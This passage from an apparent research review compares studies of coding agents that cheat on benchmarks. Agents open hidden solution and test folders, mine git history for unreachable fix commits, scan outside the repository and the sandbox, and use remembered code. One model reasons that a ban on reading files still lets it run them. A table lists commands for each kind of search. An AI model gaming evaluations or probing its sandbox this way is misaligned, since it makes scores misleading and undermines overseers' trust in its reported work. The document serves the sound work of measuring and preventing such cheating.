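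One result on DeepSWE looks especially doubtful. With the network closed, the judges found that memory had helped DeepSeek in 24.0% of runs but had never helped GLM or Qwen. These are original tasks, so it isn't clear what DeepSeek could have remembered, though it might have helped to know the rest of a project's code. The three judges disagreed on 25.1% of these runs.

The prompt bans using memory, but an instruction can't make a model forget, so the model may only have stopped writing "I recall". With the network closed, scores on SWE-bench Multilingual hardly changed under the new prompt. This could mean that the model still used recalled code without saying so, or that recalled code had rarely made the difference between passing and failing.

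### Other tests of instructions

Poolside had earlier added a one-sentence ban to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt, which also reduced lookups but did not end them. Adams and colleagues give no rates, and say they need a reliable judge before they can compare different wordings. They also report that the team behind Harbor saw drastic drops after adding a similar instruction to Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Forbidding agents to retrieve the answer leaves more room for failure than removing it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, ran 26 combinations of agent and model on tasks that ask for a missing feature. They left the git history and the network open but forbade the agents to retrieve the original code. The agents retrieved it anyway in 16% of 5,174 runs (about 830), and one model did so in 40% of its runs. The study had no comparison group without the ban, so the ban may still have prevented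 many lookups.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tests how specific a ban has to be by putting the answers in plain view. It adds a folder called `admin`, which holds the solution and the hidden tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks. A monitor records every time an agent opens them, so nobody has to interpret the transcripts.

With no warning in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% with a general warning against unintended solutions, 5.7% with a hint about an information leak, and zero with a ban on solution and test files. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general warning raised the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the rate was still 16.3% when the prompt told it not to read the `admin` folder. In one run with that last instruction, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the folder, then reasoned that this might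 be allowed because the rule only mentioned reading them.

An evaluator who knows enough about a leak to forbid it can usually remove it instead. Roth and colleagues therefore consider the general warning the most realistic test, since it is all an evaluator can use against an unknown leak. The warning reduced lookups for most models but did not eliminate them for any.

### A sandbox with nothing to find

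Gui tested eight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline. He used 20 tasks from a private collection: ten from the Linux kernel, five from FFmpeg and five from LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. Each model tried each task three times. The containers had no network access, no future commits and no unreachable git objects that could reveal the fix. The agents could read files but not change them, and had to propose a plan or a patch.

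All eight models searched for the answer on at least one task, if every pattern on Gui's list counts as a search. He sorted the searches into three tiers according to how far they went beyond an engineer's normal work:

| Tier | What the agent looks for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Future mining (low severity) | Later commits on a branch, or the fix on the project's website | `git log HEAD..origin/master`, `git ls-remote` |
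| Hidden recovery (high severity) | Commits that no ref leads to | `git fsck --unreachable`, `git verify-pack -v` |
| Out-of-repository scan (critical severity) | Newer source code or hidden tests elsewhere on the disk, or a way past the sandbox's limits | `find /`, `ls /usr/src`, `mount` |

The tiers don't measure how much an action affects a score. For example, downloading the actual fix from GitHub would belong to the lowest tier, while listing an installed library's files belongs to the highest. Some commands in the highest tier also have ordinary uses. Gui excuses package searches during an FFmpeg build repair, and the same reasoning could apply to a Linux task about a package's dependencies, but he doesn't apply it there.

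MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 searched on one, the build failure that Gui excuses. A task counts if the model searched in any of its three runs, so these counts don't show how often a model searched in a typical run.

One DeepSeek run on a Linux networking bug went through all three tiers. The agent looked for other copies of the source file, compared its branch with `origin/master`, and checked whether the temporary repository used for the clone still existed. It reasoned that it was in "a benchmark setup" and that the fix commit might still be present, so it searched for unreachable commits. It then tried to contact kernel.org. When all these attempts failed, it settled on its own plan.

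### Do harder tasks cause more searching?

According to Gui, models usually start with an honest attempt and search when they get stuck. He measured difficulty by how much the reward varied when a model tried the same task repeatedly. No model searched when asked to correct an email address in a copyright notice or to add a file type to an image format's description, two of the tasks with the least variation. Seven of the eight models searched on an LLVM task where the reward had a standard deviation of 1.025, but only two did on another where it was 0.698.

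Variation is an imperfect measure of difficulty because a task that a model always fails has a standard deviation of zero, just like one it always solves. This is less of a problem within Gui's sample because he chose tasks that models sometimes solved, but the result may not hold for tasks that are far too hard.

Roth and colleagues also found more lookups on harder tasks, measuring difficulty by the average time models needed. Both results could partly reflect run length, because an agent that runs more commands has more chances to run one that counts as a search. In Gui's experiment, the agents also couldn't edit the code and test their ideas, so they could do little except read and search.

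The timing also differs between the two experiments. In the runs with a general warning, half the first lookups that Roth and colleagues recorded came in the first quarter of the run. That doesn't necessarily contradict Gui's account, since an agent can notice a folder of solutions in its working directory long before it gets stuck.

### Is this a habit from training?

Gui's "learned shortcut" is an inference, because he didn't observe any training. The small model in *Arctic-SWE* did learn such a habit, which appeared in about 5% of attempts at training step 10 and 99% by step 200, but its images still contained the fix.

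Gui also points out that different models used similar sequences of commands. Similar training could explain this, but so could git's documentation, which gives everyone the same commands.

The NVIDIA results show that most of the searching stops when the prompt forbids it. This could happen if the models search out of a habit learned in training, or if they reasonably guess that lookups are allowed unless the prompt forbids them, so the results don't settle the question.

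### Why did Opus 4.8 search so little?

Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of Gui's patterns on 19 of the 20 tasks. On the other, the FFmpeg build failure, it only inspected installed packages. Gui concludes that Anthropic's recent models no longer have the problem people reported in earlier ones. Yet in Cursor's audit, the same model found the fix on the web in 57% of attempts and extracted it from git history in 9%.

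Opus 4.8 couldn't retrieve a fix in Gui's sandbox because the network was closed, but that doesn't explain why it didn't try. Gui counted failed requests, and the other models made many. In the NVIDIA study, closing the network barely reduced how often three other models tried. Opus 4.8 may be different and give up on the web as soon as it learns it is offline.

Part of the difference in git searches could come from the definitions. In Cursor's images, an agent might routinely run `git log --all`, notice a later commit, open it and extract the fix, which the audit would count. In Gui's clean repository, the same command shows no later commits, and he doesn't count it.

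Chance could also partly explain the git result. Suppose a model mines the git history on 9% of tasks and behaves the same way in all three runs of a task. It would have about a 15% chance of never doing so across 20 tasks. If the three runs were independent, that chance would be under 1%. Chance can't explain the difference in web lookups, because a rate of 57% would almost certainly produce some attempts in 60 runs.

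The tasks and instructions also differed. Cursor used public bugs from SWE-Bench Pro, where the hidden tests sometimes require names that the instructions don't mention. Gui's agent only had to propose a solution, while Cursor's had to produce working code. Jain saw more lookups when he told the model to work without stopping.

The harness can also affect how often a model cheats. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested models on nine kinds of task in which they could cheat. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of cases in Meta's own harness and 96.6% in a general one. On software tasks alone, Kimi K3's rate rose from 52.6% to 68.4%. Gui and Cursor used different harnesses, so some of the gap between their results may be due to the harness rather than the sandbox. Running Opus 4.8 on Gui's tasks with the network open, and then in Cursor's harness, would help separate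 these explanations.

### Who decides what counts as cheating?

The rates also depend on the definition of cheating. CAISI judges by the evaluator's intent, while Gui and Phan and colleagues consider what the agent was trying to do. The definitions lead to different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | CAISI | Gui | Ludwig and colleagues | Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `git log --all` as a routine check and finds nothing | No | No | Yes, as an attempt | No |
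| Tries to download the fix, but the network is closed | Only as unsuccessful cheating | Yes | Yes, as an attempt | Yes |
| Finds the fix by accident and uses it | Yes | Excuses the browsing, but gives no rule for using the fix | Yes | Yes |
| Writes the fix from memory | A separate problem | No | Yes, if the agent's reasoning reveals it | Gives no rule |

Gui excuses recall because the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. The software security company Endor Labs agrees that using remembered code isn't necessarily wrong in ordinary work, since human developers also rely on what they have seen before. But it forbids recall in its security benchmark, which is meant to test whether an agent can reason from the code in front of it. Endor Labs's approach seems more useful for an evaluator, because a remembered fix may be acceptable to a customer and still make a benchmark score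 misleading.

For the same reason, CAISI's standard is the better one for judging a score, though not necessarily for deciding when to penalise an agent during training, because training changes how the agent behaves in future.

Adams and colleagues argue that developers should state the rules before they penalise a model. Even if an instruction doesn't stop the lookups, it removes the excuse that the prompt was unclear. CAISI similarly advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others, and then to check the transcripts for violations. Otherwise, a model that interprets vague instructions strictly can score lower than one that ignores them.

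CAISI loosened one of its rules for a security benchmark. The old wording barred agents from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the affected program's source code. The new wording allows the download but forbids looking up detailed analyses or ready-made exploits. After CAISI revised its rules this way, its automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

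The drawback of a detailed ban, according to Phan and colleagues, is that it tests whether a model follows instructions and may also reveal to the model that someone is checking. They prefer to make the expectation clear from the situation. In their software test, they left the git history and GitHub open on 20 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and added only that the task was "a work-test for a job interview".

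Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing fix in that test. Kimi K3 looked for it on 53% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 68%. Adding "Don't cheat!" reduced Muse Spark's rate from 50% to 35%, a difference of only about three tasks. A job interview implies that candidates should do their own work, but real candidates may often consult documentation and old code, so the implied rule leaves some room for argument. Poolside's explicit sentence leaves less room, which matters if a developer uses the verdict as a penalty in training.
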